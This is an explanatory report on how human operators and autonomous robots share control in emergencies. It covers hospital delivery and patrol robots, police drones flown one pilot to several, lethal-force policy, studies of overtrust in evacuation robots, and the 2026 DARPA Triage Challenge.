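# Human and autonomous control of security and medical robots in an emergency, and the limits of operator attention

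## Three ways to divide control between people and robots

Security robots patrol buildings and grounds and send pictures and alarms to a control room. Medical robots carry medicines and linen through hospitals, help assess casualties and assist in surgery. Some of these robots move only when a person steers them, others choose their own actions, and most fleets contain both kinds. The operator is the person who drives, directs or supervises one or more robots, usually from a distance. How operators and robots divide control matters most in an emergency, when many robots may need the same operator within a few minutes.

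In a hypothetical hospital fire at night, a guard in the control room steers a camera robot towards the smoke while two patrol robots continue checking stairwells on their own. On another floor, a delivery robot carrying medicines is blocked by an empty bed that staff have left across a corridor. It stops and sends the guard a request for help, meaning a call for a decision, a confirmation or a takeover. The guard is still steering the first robot and does not see the request.

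In July 2025, ten residents died in a fire at Gabriel House, an assisted living facility in Fall River, Massachusetts. According to Snowdy, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Socially-Aware Autonomous Doorway Traversal and Payload Delivery for Emergency Assistance*, many of the victims had limited mobility and could not get through the narrow hallways once the main elevator failed. They add that accessible doors open slowly and may need someone to press a button, so people can end up queuing to pass one at a time. They want robots to help at such doorways, but a robot that stops in one makes the queue longer.

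### By robot, by function, by moment

The simplest division is by robot. The guard drives one robot while the others operate autonomously. Everyone can see who is responsible for what, and a shift supervisor can write the assignments on a whiteboard. This division fails when an autonomous robot faces a decision that nobody wants it to make alone.

Dividing control by function means splitting a single robot's work between the robot and a person. A patrol robot finds its own way along a corridor, but a person decides whether to use force against an intruder. A medical robot may carry a kit to a casualty and measure a pulse, while a clinician decides on the treatment.

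The third way is to divide control by time, so that it passes back and forth between person and robot as the situation changes. Each transfer, in either direction, is a handover. Kiwibot's *Emergency Response Plan* (2022) describes one version for small delivery vehicles. The vehicle normally drives itself and gives way to emergency vehicles, but remote supervisors can take control to stop it or move it out of the way.

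The person who takes over may also be standing next to the robot. When UNC Hospitals in North Carolina was expanding its fleet of delivery robots from 2 to 18, UNC Health Care's *The TUG robots are coming* (2018) told staff to push the red button in an emergency and move the robot aside, but never into a stairwell or closet. The robots counted as carts under fire codes, so when the alarm sounded staff had to clear them from exit passageways and doorways. This arrangement needs no radio link or remote expert, but it adds up to 18 carts for staff to move when they may also have patients to move.

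Four terms describe the resulting modes of control:

- **Teleoperation:** a person steers the robot's movements directly from a distance.
- **Human in the loop:** the robot may not take a given action until a person approves it.
- **Human on the loop:** the robot acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
- **Autonomous action:** the robot chooses and carries out an action without approval or live supervision.

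Usage of these terms varies. Immanuel Barshi, who writes about automation and the people who oversee it, describes a person as "in the loop" when they control the machine directly, which is closer to teleoperation. He describes a person as "on the loop" when they supervise without direct control, which he says works only if they are ready to step in. A hospital and its supplier could therefore sign a contract requiring a human in the loop and mean different things by it. The four definitions above apply to individual actions, not whole machines, so the guard's patrol robot can steer autonomously and still have a human in the loop for any action involving force.

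### Levels of automation, function by function

Engineers long described automation as a single scale. *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) reproduces a ten-level version based on the work of Thomas Sheridan, a researcher on supervisory control. At level 1, the machine offers no help and the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4, it offers a full set of options, then a few, then one. At level 5, it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6, it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion before acting. From level 7 to level 9, it acts first and tells the person less and less. At level 10, it decides everything and ignores the person.

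A single ladder suits a machine with a single job. A robot in a burning hospital has several, and Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separated four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Designers can set the level of automation for each function on its own. In the hospital fire the settings might look like this:

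| Function | Robot the guard drives | Patrol robot | Delivery robot at the bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Guard points the camera | Robot | Robot |
| Analysing it | Guard | Robot flags smoke or a person, guard checks | Robot detects that the way is blocked |
| Deciding | Guard | Robot picks the route, guard decides on force | Robot proposes a detour, guard approves |
| Acting | Guard steers | Robot | Robot, after approval |

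On Sheridan's scale of automation, the patrol robot ranks near the top for gathering information, in the middle for analysis, and at one of two levels for making decisions, depending on the decision. Calling the robot "autonomous" doesn't tell the guard how much it does on its own at each stage.

The speed at which a robot must react also determines part of the division. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Networked Humanoid Intelligence*, a survey of human-shaped robots that work over a network, point out that the delay in reaching a nearby server is acceptable for planning but not for balance. One system they describe combines slow reasoning with movement control that updates 200 times a second and joint control that runs at thousands of cycles a second. No operator could supply corrections at that rate, and a late correction can make a walking robot fall. Nguyen and colleagues conclude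 that designers should decide separately for each function how much it depends on the network. The same reasoning applies to dependence on an operator, who is slower than any server, so an operator can reasonably choose which ward a humanoid enters, but the robot's onboard controls have to keep it upright.

### Consent and exception

At level 5 (management by consent), the robot acts only after a person approves, so it waits if the operator doesn't respond. At level 6 (management by exception), it goes ahead unless a person objects.

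Suppose the delivery robot works out a detour through a ward. Under consent, it sends the proposal and waits. If the guard takes four minutes to look, the corridor has two obstacles in it for that time and the medicines are late. Under exception, the robot sends the same message, waits perhaps twenty seconds and sets off, possibly into a ward that nurses are emptying. A busy guard therefore causes missing actions under consent and unwanted actions under exception. Which is worse depends on the action. Few people would want a robot to use force because nobody objected in time, or to hold back a defibrillator because nobody approved it.

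Another weakness of consent is that people in a hurry may approve actions they should reject. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descent scenarios while responding to air traffic control clearances. Every scenario contained a conflict, either between goals within the clearance or in the way the aircraft's automation carried it out. The pilots often failed to detect the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation proceed. They did worst on conflicts in how the automation carried out the clearance, and were most likely to miss these when it did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute the failures to poor feedback from the system and the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do next. A guard with four robots would probably find it harder to detect conflicts than these trained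 pilots did with one aircraft each, in which case requiring consent would let bad actions through as well as delay good ones.

People's preferences do not solve this. *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found that they strongly preferred consent, most often citing control as the reason. High time pressure, high workload and low task criticality shifted them towards exception. This is understandable because exception takes less effort, but a busy person is also the least likely to catch a bad action before it happens. In the same survey, 78.2% of the pilots reported that automation had surprised them at some point.

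Dekker and Woods studied what control by exception demands of the person who is supposed to intervene. They showed four air traffic controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher a mock radar display of a future airspace in which aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only for exceptions. One aircraft then lost its radio and altitude reporting just after announcing a climb, close to a stream of rush-hour traffic. One controller proposed taking control of all the incoming aircraft, and another predicted "a mad scramble". Requiring every aircraft to announce its manoeuvres first would have overloaded a controller who was already handling an emergency. If the controller took over only the leading aircraft, nobody could be sure what the ones behind would do. The group agreed on none of these options and finally asked whether they had to do anything.

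Dekker and Woods call this a double bind. Early intervention is hard to justify because the evidence is thin and the controller must restrict many aircraft that may turn out not to matter, but by the time the evidence is good, it is too late to act. In their view, an automatic alarm does not solve the problem, because its threshold is usually set too early or too late. They recommend instead that the machine continuously report how hard it is working to keep things on target, so that the person can look into the trouble before having to take over. For the delivery robot, that might mean sending a message that two of its three routes have closed while the third is still open.

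The study was small and concerned aircraft, and participants worked on static displays without a hard time limit. A real controller or guard would have less time to think, so the difficulty is probably greater in practice than in the experiment.

### Sharing corridors, airspace and radio links

The controllers' worry about taking over only a few aircraft applies directly to a mixed fleet. Autonomous robots can avoid each other by exchanging planned routes, but a teleoperated robot has no route to share because its operator steers it from moment to moment. The hospital's patrol robots therefore can't predict the movements of a robot that the guard is driving. Drones over the roof have the same problem, and they can't pull over as a robot in a corridor can.

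Somebody therefore has to decide who goes first. Changi General Hospital's *Robotics Middleware for Healthcare (RoMi-H)* (2021) describes one method, from a Singapore hospital that connects fleets of different makes to the same lifts and doors. Each fleet proposes its preferred route, then offers alternatives that would accommodate the other fleets' proposals. Software called a third-party judge picks the combination with the lowest penalty. The penalty may be the sum of all the delays, and the hospital can weight each delay by the importance of the task. Without weights, delaying a linen delivery counts as much as delaying a blood delivery, so somebody has to set them before a fire starts.

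Changi General Hospital distinguishes between robots that accept a destination from an outside system and robots that only report their own plans and accept instructions to pause or resume. If a robot of the second kind is in a stretcher's path, a central system can stop it but cannot send it elsewhere.

Things that people push or steer have to enter the plan some other way. Open-RMF is an open software framework for the same task. Gerkey of Open-RMF told Robotics 247, in *Open-RMF Addresses Growing Robotics Interoperability Needs*, that its traffic manager can include a bed that staff are pushing, so that robots can plan around its position. The traffic manager could treat the guard's robot the same way, as an object with a known position, an unknown destination and right of way.

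There is less agreement on where the other robots should go when the alarm sounds. Changi General Hospital's *Robotics Middleware for Healthcare* (2020) gives "find a nearby parking spot" as the typical behaviour, while Gerkey wants robots to move to the sides of hallways. In California, a hospital's plan must go further and address how the robots will go to holding rooms with smoke detection, stay out of cross-corridor doors that the alarm has released, and avoid interfering with the recall of the lifts. Timmins lists these requirements in *Robots & Robotics in Hospitals* (2023), drawing on *Automated Guided Vehicle Systems (AGVS)* (2020), a policy notice from the state's health planning office, OSHPD. A robot at the side of a hallway leaves room for a nurse to walk past, but it may still take up width that the building code reserves for escape.

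These behaviours seem to have had little testing. TRL-RMF's *Basic Test Videos* cover four trials of this kind of software, and the results table puts a warning sign next to the trial in which robots must drive to a safe parking spot when the emergency alarm sounds. People in the corridor also need to know the rules. In Tampere University's *Navigating Future Hospital Logistics*, logistics staff looked forward to having a robot, but participants wanted traffic rules for shared corridors, clearer signals about turning and priority, and guidelines for emergencies.

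Radio traffic needs an order of priority for the same reason. Teleoperation requires steady video and prompt steering commands. An autonomous robot needs to send only short messages until it requests help, and then the operator wants its video too. If the network treats all traffic alike, routine footage from an empty stairwell can delay the command to stop the guard's robot.

### What a crisis changes at once

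An emergency strains all these arrangements. More requests arrive because one event disturbs the whole fleet. When an alarm closes the fire doors and recalls the lifts, every robot relying on them loses its route in the same minute, so the guard gets requests all at once that might come hours apart on an ordinary night.

The guard also has less time for each request, because there are more requests to answer and the fire imposes deadlines that linen deliveries don't have. Staff on the scene cannot easily help because, as Snowdy and colleagues note, emergency personnel are busy with the evacuation. This lowers the fan-out, the number of robots one operator can keep working at once, just when the fleet needs the most attention.

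In an emergency, conditions are unfamiliar to both the robots and the guard. A route that worked every night for a year may now be blocked by a bed, filled with smoke, or crowded with people moving the other way. The guard cannot rely on what each robot usually does, and has to work out what it is facing before giving a sensible answer.

Communications also get weaker, because fire can damage equipment and cut power, and many people start using the same networks. Makers have begun to design for this. Diligent, which makes the hospital delivery robot Moxi, says version 2.0 runs all its safety and autonomy functions on board and can finish a task without Wi-Fi, according to *Diligent Begins Rolling Out Moxi 2.0 Delivery Robot for Hospitals* in Manufacturing Business Technology. The company's claim concerns what the robot can do without a person. The guard's robot stops being useful once the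 video freezes. For the others, a dead link has the same effect as a guard who never answers. Unless its designers have given it a fallback state for when it can neither continue safely nor reach a person, a robot under consent waits for approval that cannot arrive, and one under exception goes ahead after a warning that nobody received.

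## Security robots and police drones in an emergency

Police drones combine human and autonomous control. In a drone-as-first-responder programme, a police department keeps drones in charging docks on rooftops and sends one to an emergency call, often ahead of the officers. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates these flights but has no separate rules for them. The FAA's *Part 91 Public Aircraft/Public Safety Operations Certificate of Waiver and Authorization (CoW/A)* (2025) calls drone as first responder "a concept, not a special set of flight regulations". Each department therefore decides how to divide the work between pilot and drone, although published accounts describe similar arrangements.

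### From the call to the return flight

In Dallas, the drone pilots are experienced police officers who watch 911 calls arrive and choose which ones to answer. The city's programme began on 20 May 2026 with eight docks on the roofs of fire stations. According to Police1's *Inside Dallas PD's Drone as First Responder program*, the pilots respond to nearly every vehicle collision within two miles of a dock and use their judgement for other calls. Police1's *The hidden return on DFR* reports that pilots in Cincinnati can start earlier because they listen to callers live while the dispatcher is still gathering information.

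Software handles the launch and the flight to the call. In the FAA's *Drone Debrief*, David Cameron, who created the programme in Campbell, California, explains that the dock opens and the drone takes off and follows a pre-programmed route. *Episode 8* (2026), a webinar by the American drone maker Skydio, shows a pilot clicking on a call and the drone flying there by itself, avoiding buildings and following the terrain. The pilot can take the controls at any point, so the flight has a human on the loop.

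At the scene, the pilot searches by turning the camera, zooming in or changing the drone's height. Police1 describes a case in Dallas in which a man phoned 911 and threatened to jump off a parking garage. The pilot found him with a thermal camera, and the police sent two cars instead of the 15 they would have used to search the building.

Identification is also the pilot's job in Dallas. When a caller reported an angry man waving a gun in the street, the pilot saw that he was holding a phone and told the responding officers, who turned off their lights and sirens. If a pilot mistook a gun for a phone, the officers would arrive less prepared than if no drone had flown.

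Private security companies leave more of this step to software. Sunflower Labs makes drones that guard homes and commercial sites. Its software estimates whether a person on the site is a resident, a worker, a delivery driver or someone unknown, and can send the security team a spoken alert, according to Design Development Today's *Startup Granted FAA Waiver Allowing One Pilot to Fly Up to Six*. The guard hears the software's conclusion first and has to look at the video to check it.

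Sergeant Yancy Graves, who runs the Dallas programme, says his pilots "don't make decisions. They give information." Officers on the ground do decide whether and how to make arrests or use force, but a pilot's information can determine whether any officer comes at all. Cincinnati's chief of staff, Kristen Cosgrove, said at a session sponsored by Skydio that the department called off a field officer 21% of the time. In Pearland, Texas, the former officer who started the programme told the FAA that drones alone cleared 24% to 25% of 911 calls. Many of these calls are probably trivial, such as a collision where both cars have already left, but the percentages don't show how many of the cancellations were correct.

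When the work is done, the pilot presses a button and the drone flies back and lands by itself. It also returns on its own if the battery runs low or the connection fails.

Even with this much automation, the programme depends on good communication. Dallas used a docked drone at a football fan festival during the 2026 World Cup. Graves said the lessons included giving the drone's radio priority on cellular networks and having pilots describe precisely where a person is, because an officer in a crowd does not have the pilot's view. Dallas pilots can send officers a link to the live video, which helps if the officer has a free hand and time to look.

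### Several drones, one pilot

Two officers from Elk Grove, California, recall in Police1's *What is the biggest change coming to police drone operations* that each drone originally needed a pilot and a visual observer, who watched the sky. Many programmes no longer use an observer because they have docks and onboard navigation. Suppliers now want each pilot to fly several drones.

In September 2025, the FAA allowed the Las Vegas police to have one pilot oversee up to four Skydio drones. According to Skydio's announcement, *The BVLOS Revolution Continues* by Player and Stoltz, the New York Power Authority received a similar approval in January 2026, and 12 more agencies, including the New York and San Francisco police, followed in March. That brought the total to 14 holders, one of them a power utility. DroneXL, a trade publication, still reported that total in August. It had noted in March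 that the announcement omitted the conditions attached to each waiver.

Some private security companies also have approval for one pilot to oversee several drones. Titan Protection, based in Kansas City, is allowed to have one pilot oversee four automated drones across several states, according to DroneLife's *Titan Protection Receives FAA Approval for One-to-Many Drone Operations* (2026). Its pilots work from a remote operations centre (Titan Protection, 2026). Sunflower Labs has a waiver for six drones per pilot.

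These agencies are a small minority of those with a waiver to fly drones beyond visual line of sight, meaning out of the pilot's view. *Hundreds of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across the Country* (2026), by the digital rights group EFF, counted more than 1,000 agencies that received such a waiver between April 2025 and February 2026. By 30 November 2026, the FAA listed 1,600 of these waivers. Many holders have not started a programme, and the standard waiver assumes one pilot per drone. In March, Skydio said over 1,100 agencies had the standard waiver, so roughly one in 80 could also fly several drones per pilot.

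It is not entirely clear how hard the larger permission is to get. Player and Stoltz describe a streamlined process for public safety agencies. According to Zoldi's *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders*, John Meehan of the FAA said at a spring 2026 conference that the agency still reviewed public safety applications case by case and typically limited the ratio to about one to four. Both accounts can be true if the paperwork is standard but the FAA decides each application individually.

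Meehan said there would be no single template, because suppliers' software and controls differ so much. Applicants must show that going from one drone to three does not make a mid-air collision or an injury on the ground more likely. They must also show that the pilot keeps adequate situation awareness, which means correctly understanding what is happening and what will happen next. The FAA has also funded a study of pilots flying several drones. However, the FAA's test concerns flight safety, and a pilot could fly four drones without hitting anything but miss a person collapsing on one of the screens.

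### What the pilot does with four drones

The limit of four refers to drones per pilot, not emergencies per pilot. In the webinar, Sujoy Banerjee, Skydio's director of product management, described three ways to use more than one drone. A fresh drone can relieve one whose battery is running low, so that the pilot keeps watching the same scene. A pilot can also send a second drone to a new call while the first call is winding down, or handle two active calls at once.

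In the first two uses, the pilot has one scene that matters and software handles the drones in transit. Only the third requires divided attention, and Banerjee was cautious about it. He advised against chasing two stolen vehicles at once and suggested combining a high-priority call, such as a person with a weapon, with a quieter one, such as watching a house in case a suspect leaves. But if the suspect walks out while the armed person is moving, the pilot has two urgent scenes and has to neglect one. The pilot may not realize this, because an important event on an unwatched video feed does not necessarily trigger an alarm.

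Skydio leaves some flying tasks to the pilot. The pilot's commands go to the selected drone, whose video has a white border. During the demonstration, Banerjee noticed that both of his drones were flying at about 100 feet and moved one of them higher. Software would have made drones from the same site pause for each other and alerted their pilots, but in March Skydio had not yet extended this feature to all its drones, and the feature did not cover other makes.

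A pilot can also pause all the drones, send them all home or make them all descend with a single click. The last command, meant for avoiding a low-flying helicopter or aeroplane, brings every drone down to 100 feet. This removes the kind of height separation that Banerjee had just set up by hand, so drones in the same area then depend on the software to keep them apart.

### The staffing claims

Suppliers promote these approvals mainly as a way to save on staff. Skydio modelled a mid-sized city with 18 drones in five locations, operating day and night. With one drone per pilot, the city needed an average of three pilots on duty and about 15 on the payroll, and pilots accounted for around 40% of the programme's cost. With several drones per pilot, the average on duty fell to two and the total cost fell by 10%.

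This simulation comes from a seller and models ordinary demand. It shows the biggest saving in the busiest hours, when at least one fewer pilot is needed per hour. A city that cuts those pilots will have fewer on shift if a large fire or a shooting happens during a busy evening.

Las Vegas has used the approval differently. According to Skydio, the city's police had two pilots on the night shift and more than 30 docks, so most of the drones would have sat idle if each pilot had flown only one. Flying several per pilot let the department use more of them without cutting staff, although two pilots with four drones each could still have only eight in the air.

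Sunflower Labs claims that one pilot can support at least 18 installed drone systems. Each drone can fly for up to eight hours a day, a third of the time, so a pilot who can handle six drones in the air at once can cover 18 sites if the flights are spread evenly over the day. But in a storm or a power cut, when customers most need the drones, alarms may go off at most of the 18 sites within minutes, and any drones beyond the sixth have to wait.

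Neither Skydio nor the police departments appear to have published how often a pilot handles two active scenes, or how long one of them goes unwatched. These figures would be more useful for judging the claims than the number of drones in the air.

### The missing federal rule

All these operators rely on waivers because the United States has no general rule for routine flights beyond visual line of sight. The FAA proposed one, Part 108, on 7 August 2025. By law, it had 16 months, until 7 December 2026, to issue the final version. As of 3 December, the FAA had still not issued it, and the rule had been under White House regulatory review since 10 July, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

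Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, attributed part of the delay to worries about tying the rule to today's technology, according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*. A government shutdown and a second round of public comments also delayed the rule.

One provision of the proposal could reduce the pilot's workload by requiring crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones in some circumstances. At present, the drone operator must avoid such aircraft, which gets harder with each additional drone in the air. The proposal makes exceptions around airports and heliports and over the most densely populated areas, so many police drones in large cities would probably benefit little.

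### Patrol robots and the monitoring centre

A typical ground patrol robot drives its route by itself and checks for people, open doors or unusual heat. When something looks wrong, it sends an alarm and video to a guard on site or in a remote monitoring centre. The guard decides what the alarm means, may speak to the person through the robot's loudspeaker, and calls colleagues or the police if necessary. The robot cannot detain anyone, so its usefulness in an emergency depends on how quickly somebody answers the alarm.

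Makers of patrol robots publish less than drone companies do. There appear to be no public figures for how many patrol robots one person in a monitoring centre covers, how many alarms arrive per hour or how long an alarm goes unanswered. A building owner comparing suppliers would have to ask them for these figures.

The incidents that reached the press mostly involved single robots made by Knightscope, a Californian company. In 2016, parents said one of its robots had knocked down their toddler at a shopping centre in Palo Alto, while the company said the child had run into the machine. In 2017, another robot drove into a fountain at an office complex in Washington. Both were failures of movement, and a remote guard could hardly have reacted in time to prevent either.

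In 2019, NBC News reported that a woman in Huntington Park, California, had seen a fight break out near a park and pressed the emergency button on a Knightscope robot marked "police". The robot told her to step out of the way and continued its patrol. The police chief said the button was not yet connected to his department and that calls went to the company. Another bystander phoned 911. The robot had worked as configured, but the woman lost time because she reasonably assumed the button would reach the police.

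### Force

People can still make every decision when a robot uses force. On 7 July 2016, a gunman killed five police officers in Dallas and then took cover in a college building. After hours of negotiation failed, officers attached explosives to a bomb-disposal robot, steered it close to him and detonated the charge, which killed him. Officers teleoperated the robot throughout, and people chose the target, the method and the timing. It was apparently the first time that American police had used a robot to kill someone.

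San Francisco debated the same arrangement in November 2022, when its Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 to let the police use robots for lethal force if lives were in imminent danger and other options would not work. The police department said it had no plans to fit robots with guns, but that a robot might carry explosives to a violent suspect. Only a few senior officers could have authorised this. A week later, after protests, the board reversed its decision, banning lethal use for the time being and sending the question back to a committee.

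Supporters of the policy argued that a robot keeps officers out of the line of fire. Opponents feared that a remote weapon would make the police more willing to kill. The supporters' argument can also count against lethal force. Officers can legally shoot to protect themselves, but if the suspect can reach only a robot, they may have time to wait. The case for lethal force then depends on whether the suspect can still hurt anyone else, as the Dallas police believed the gunman could. The Dallas method did not require the robot to make a decision, so a policy that banned only autonomous weapons would not have prohibited it.

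The Pentagon has tested giving robots much more of the work. On 15 October 2026, its research agency DARPA ran four driverless ground vehicles at Fort Knox, Kentucky, as part of its RACER programme. An operator received a simulated threat report with satellite imagery and sent the vehicles to search the area. One went ahead while the others waited. Halfway up a hill it detected a possible target, stopped and waited for orders, according to OKDiario's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*. Two more vehicles moved up to cover it, and a simulated rocket hit a target about 300 yards away.

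Movement, detection and tracking were autonomous, but the engagement had a human in the loop. The robots "don't pull the trigger until a human says pull the trigger", as DARPA's technical adviser Jason Gregory put it in Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*. Waiting for a human decision takes time, and a vehicle waiting on a hillside would be exposed in a real battle. Commanders would feel some pressure to answer quickly or to relax the requirement for human approval.

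The quality of an approval depends on what the operator sees. In the exercise, a person saw each detection as an image cropped from the robot's recording. A crop can show a vehicle clearly and leave out the people standing beside it. The operator also doesn't see targets that the software missed. The airline pilots in Olson and Sarter's experiment often approved actions that conflicted with their goals, even though they had a whole cockpit of instruments to consult. The exercise, with four vehicles and a staged target, was too easy to show whether an operator would do better than those pilots given dozens of detections in a few minutes.

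In *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024), Holbrook and colleagues asked participants to judge whether people in briefly displayed images were enemies or civilians, and to decide whether to fire. A robot then gave an opinion chosen at random. When it disagreed, participants changed their minds in most cases, and their accuracy fell. They were not soldiers and nobody was at risk, so the size of the effect may be different on the battlefield. But the result is a reason to doubt that a person's approval is an independent check when the machine has already labelled the target.

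### Following a robot through smoke

Members of the public also trust robots, and in an evacuation there may be no trained operator to catch a robot's mistake. Robinette and colleagues (2016) tested this trust in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*. A robot led each of 26 participants to a meeting room. It took half of them there directly, but with the other half it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles there. The participants didn't know that a hidden researcher was steering it.

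While each participant was in the meeting room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off the alarm. When the participant opened the door, they saw the robot, now lit up and pointing to an exit at the back of the building. They could also leave the way they had come in, which had an exit sign. All 26 participants followed the robot, including the 13 who had just watched it get lost.

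The researchers then tested 16 more people with robots that performed worse. Some participants saw the robot break down and heard an experimenter say it was broken, and most of them still followed its directions in the emergency. In the last variation, the robot pointed six people towards a dark room with furniture blocking the doorway. Two went in, two stayed beside the robot until the experimenters fetched them, and two left the way they had come.

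The result comes from 42 people, mostly students, in one building. Some may have guessed that a university would not put them in danger. In the main experiment, the back exit was real, so following the robot did no harm, and people might reasonably have supposed that an emergency robot was leading them to a safer way out. The dark room is a harder test because the robot's advice was visibly bad. Only two of the six people in that test obeyed it fully.

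Other studies have had mixed results. In a virtual maze, Robinette and colleagues (2017) found that self-reported trust dropped by about half after the robot performed badly, and people who trusted it less were less likely to use it again. Perhaps real smoke and a physical robot make people less critical, or perhaps a robot on a screen is easier to ignore. No one seems to have fully repeated the smoke experiment with a larger and more varied group.

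*Piggybacking Robots* (Booth et al., 2017) tested trust in a security setting, using a robot that asked people to let it into a locked student dormitory. Only 3 of 16 individuals did so, but 16 of 21 did when it posed as a food delivery robot. Of the 15 people who thought it might be carrying a bomb, 13 opened the door anyway. The groups are small, and letting a robot in is not the same as following one through smoke. Still, in both experiments people noticed a reason for doubt and complied.

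Building managers therefore cannot count on evacuees to catch a guide robot's errors. In the hospital fire, a robot stuck in a corridor with its arrow still lit might send people the wrong way while the guard is busy with another machine. As a simple precaution, a robot that has lost its way could switch off its arrow before asking for help.

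## Medical robots, from casualty triage to surgery

When a disaster leaves many people wounded, medics start with triage, sorting casualties by how urgently they need care. But they have to find the casualties first, and searching a collapsed building takes time they could spend treating people. The DARPA Triage Challenge, a three-year competition, tested whether robots could find casualties and help sort them. Its final took place from 5 to 13 November 2026 at Disaster City, a training centre near College Station, Texas.

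The University of Maryland's RoboScout team won the $1.5 million grand prize with custom-built drones and three of Boston Dynamics' Spot robot dogs. RoboScout and its medics reportedly found every casualty, while medics working without robots found about half. But people steered RoboScout's robots for almost 40% of each run. These figures come from an Ars Technica report summarised in UA.News' *У США університетська команда виграла $1,5 млн у конкурсі оборонного агентства* and Infobae's *Un equipo universitario ganó USD 1,5 millones con perros robot y drones* (2026). DARPA does not appear to have published detailed scores.

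### How the final worked

According to DARPA, the robots first took four tests without medics. In one, they had 15 minutes to find as many casualties as possible, with a penalty for each false alarm. In a five-minute test of rapid triage, DARPA gave the teams the casualties' positions in advance so that the search would not affect the score. Another test covered types of injury, alertness and evacuation priority, and an optional one covered heart and breathing rates.

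The best four teams went on to work with medics. TecnoAndroid's *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* describes two 25-minute semi-final scenarios: the aftermath of a tornado at an open-air market by day and an attack on a military base at night. The top two teams then competed at an infrastructure site with civilian and military casualties. Jeremy Pamplin, a doctor and retired army colonel, ran the competition for DARPA. His plan for the final, *DARPA Triage Challenge*, had medics enter five minutes after the robots and look at the robots' findings before starting triage.

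About 500 volunteers, chosen from nearly 8,000 applicants, played the casualties. They wore fake wounds and simulated blood. The organisers had warmed the blood so that it cooled on the ground like real blood, presumably for the thermal cameras. Each actor carried a small white box with an earpiece that signalled when their condition was getting worse. Chest sensors recorded the actors' real heart and breathing rates so DARPA could check the robots' estimates.

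Published casualty counts for the market scenario differ. Infobae reports 54. TecnoAndroid gives the same number in its introduction but later says that each semi-final scenario, including the market, had 34. Pamplin's plan allowed for up to 50 casualties on a course, so 34 is more likely.

### What the robots measured

The drones searched open ground with colour and thermal cameras and a laser rangefinder. The robot dogs went inside buildings and looked under vehicles, using colour, thermal and 3D cameras, radar, a microphone and a loudspeaker. Ground robots had to stay at least two metres from casualties and drones at least six, so they had to assess everyone without touching them.

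To take a pulse, the robot dog extends its arm and points a high-resolution camera at the person's forehead and cheeks. Each heartbeat very slightly changes the skin's colour. The software records the colour over time and looks for the strongest repeating change. A change that repeats 1.2 times a second, for example, means 72 beats a minute. A 3D camera measures breathing from the movement of the chest. According to Herschbach (2026), writing for the university, RoboScout won a separate $12,500 award for the accuracy of its vital-sign measurements.

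The team's software combines evidence from several robots and sensors into one assessment of each casualty, team leader Derek Paley told WTOP News in *Can AI turn a robot dog into a first responder?* (2025). Medics see the results on a phone or tablet, as photographs and coloured pins on a map. A robot that finds someone critically injured can also call for help by shouting "Medic, medic!"

### The result and the autonomy bonus

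Paley admitted that nothing worked for RoboScout on the first day, and the team retrained its models overnight. It came second in the semi-finals and then beat DART, which had won both earlier rounds of the competition. DART used only drones, which were very fast but could assess each casualty only once.

RoboScout's robots kept returning to casualties after the medics arrived. In the last round, the team paused treatment five minutes before the end to review its priorities and found three people with internal bleeding who had at first seemed stable. It is unclear whether a robot's second reading or a medic's second look revealed the bleeding. Either way, someone had to decide to pause treatment, which is difficult when the patients being treated are obviously in trouble.

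DARPA's scoring favoured the parts of the job that suit robots. Half of the score depended on how quickly and accurately the machines found and sorted casualties, and another 30% on choosing whom to evacuate. Only 20% depended on how many severely injured people the medics treated before they would have died. A team could therefore score highly with fairly ordinary results in treatment.

DARPA also awarded 15 bonus points if the machines operated autonomously for at least 60% of the scenario. Teams could therefore steer their robots for up to 40% of the time, or 10 minutes in a 25-minute scenario, and still collect the bonus. RoboScout's share of manual control was just under that limit, which is probably not a coincidence. The team had every reason to use its whole allowance if steering helped at all, and to stop there even if more steering would have helped further, so the share reflects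 the rule more than how much help the robots needed.

The share of time a robot works autonomously is also a crude measure of its operator's work. A robot that crosses an open field by itself for 15 minutes but needs a person at every doorway could still qualify for the bonus. It is also unclear how DARPA counted a minute in which a person steered one robot while the rest worked alone. Fan-out depends on how many robots can work alone in this way and on the number of operators, which neither DARPA nor the university seems to have published.

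The missing number of operators also affects the main comparison. DARPA compared two medics working alone with two medics who had robots and an additional crew to steer them, so some of the improvement may have come from having more people. A fairer test would give the medics without robots the same number of extra helpers, perhaps with ordinary drones, and count the casualties they found.

Herschbach reports that DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, nevertheless said the competition had "decisively proven" the superiority of human-machine teams. The difference between all of the casualties and half of them is large, and extra helpers are unlikely to explain all of it. But the final had only a few runs and did not separate the robots' contribution from their operators'.

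### What actors cannot show

It made sense for DARPA to stage disasters because real ones are unpredictable and trauma patients cannot agree in advance to take part in an experiment. Using actors also let it give several teams similar scenes and check their answers against known injuries.

Actors cannot fake abnormal vital signs, however, so for that test DARPA used people pedalling on exercise bikes and endurance athletes with resting heart rates of around 40. A cyclist with a fast pulse usually has plenty of blood in the skin. Someone who is bleeding heavily may also have a fast pulse, but their skin is often pale and cold, which probably gives a camera that depends on skin colour a much weaker signal. An accurate reading from the cyclist is therefore weak evidence that the robot could measure the pulse of a patient who is bleeding heavily.

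Even perfect vital signs might not be enough to identify who needs life-saving treatment. In a parallel competition, teams tried to predict this using data from real trauma patients. Pamplin reports the 2025 results as balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for patients who needed a treatment and for those who did not, so guessing scores 50%. With vital signs alone, five of the nine teams scored above 70% in predicting who would need blood products, and none scored above 80%. These patients wore hospital sensors, so a robot working from two metres away would probably do worse.

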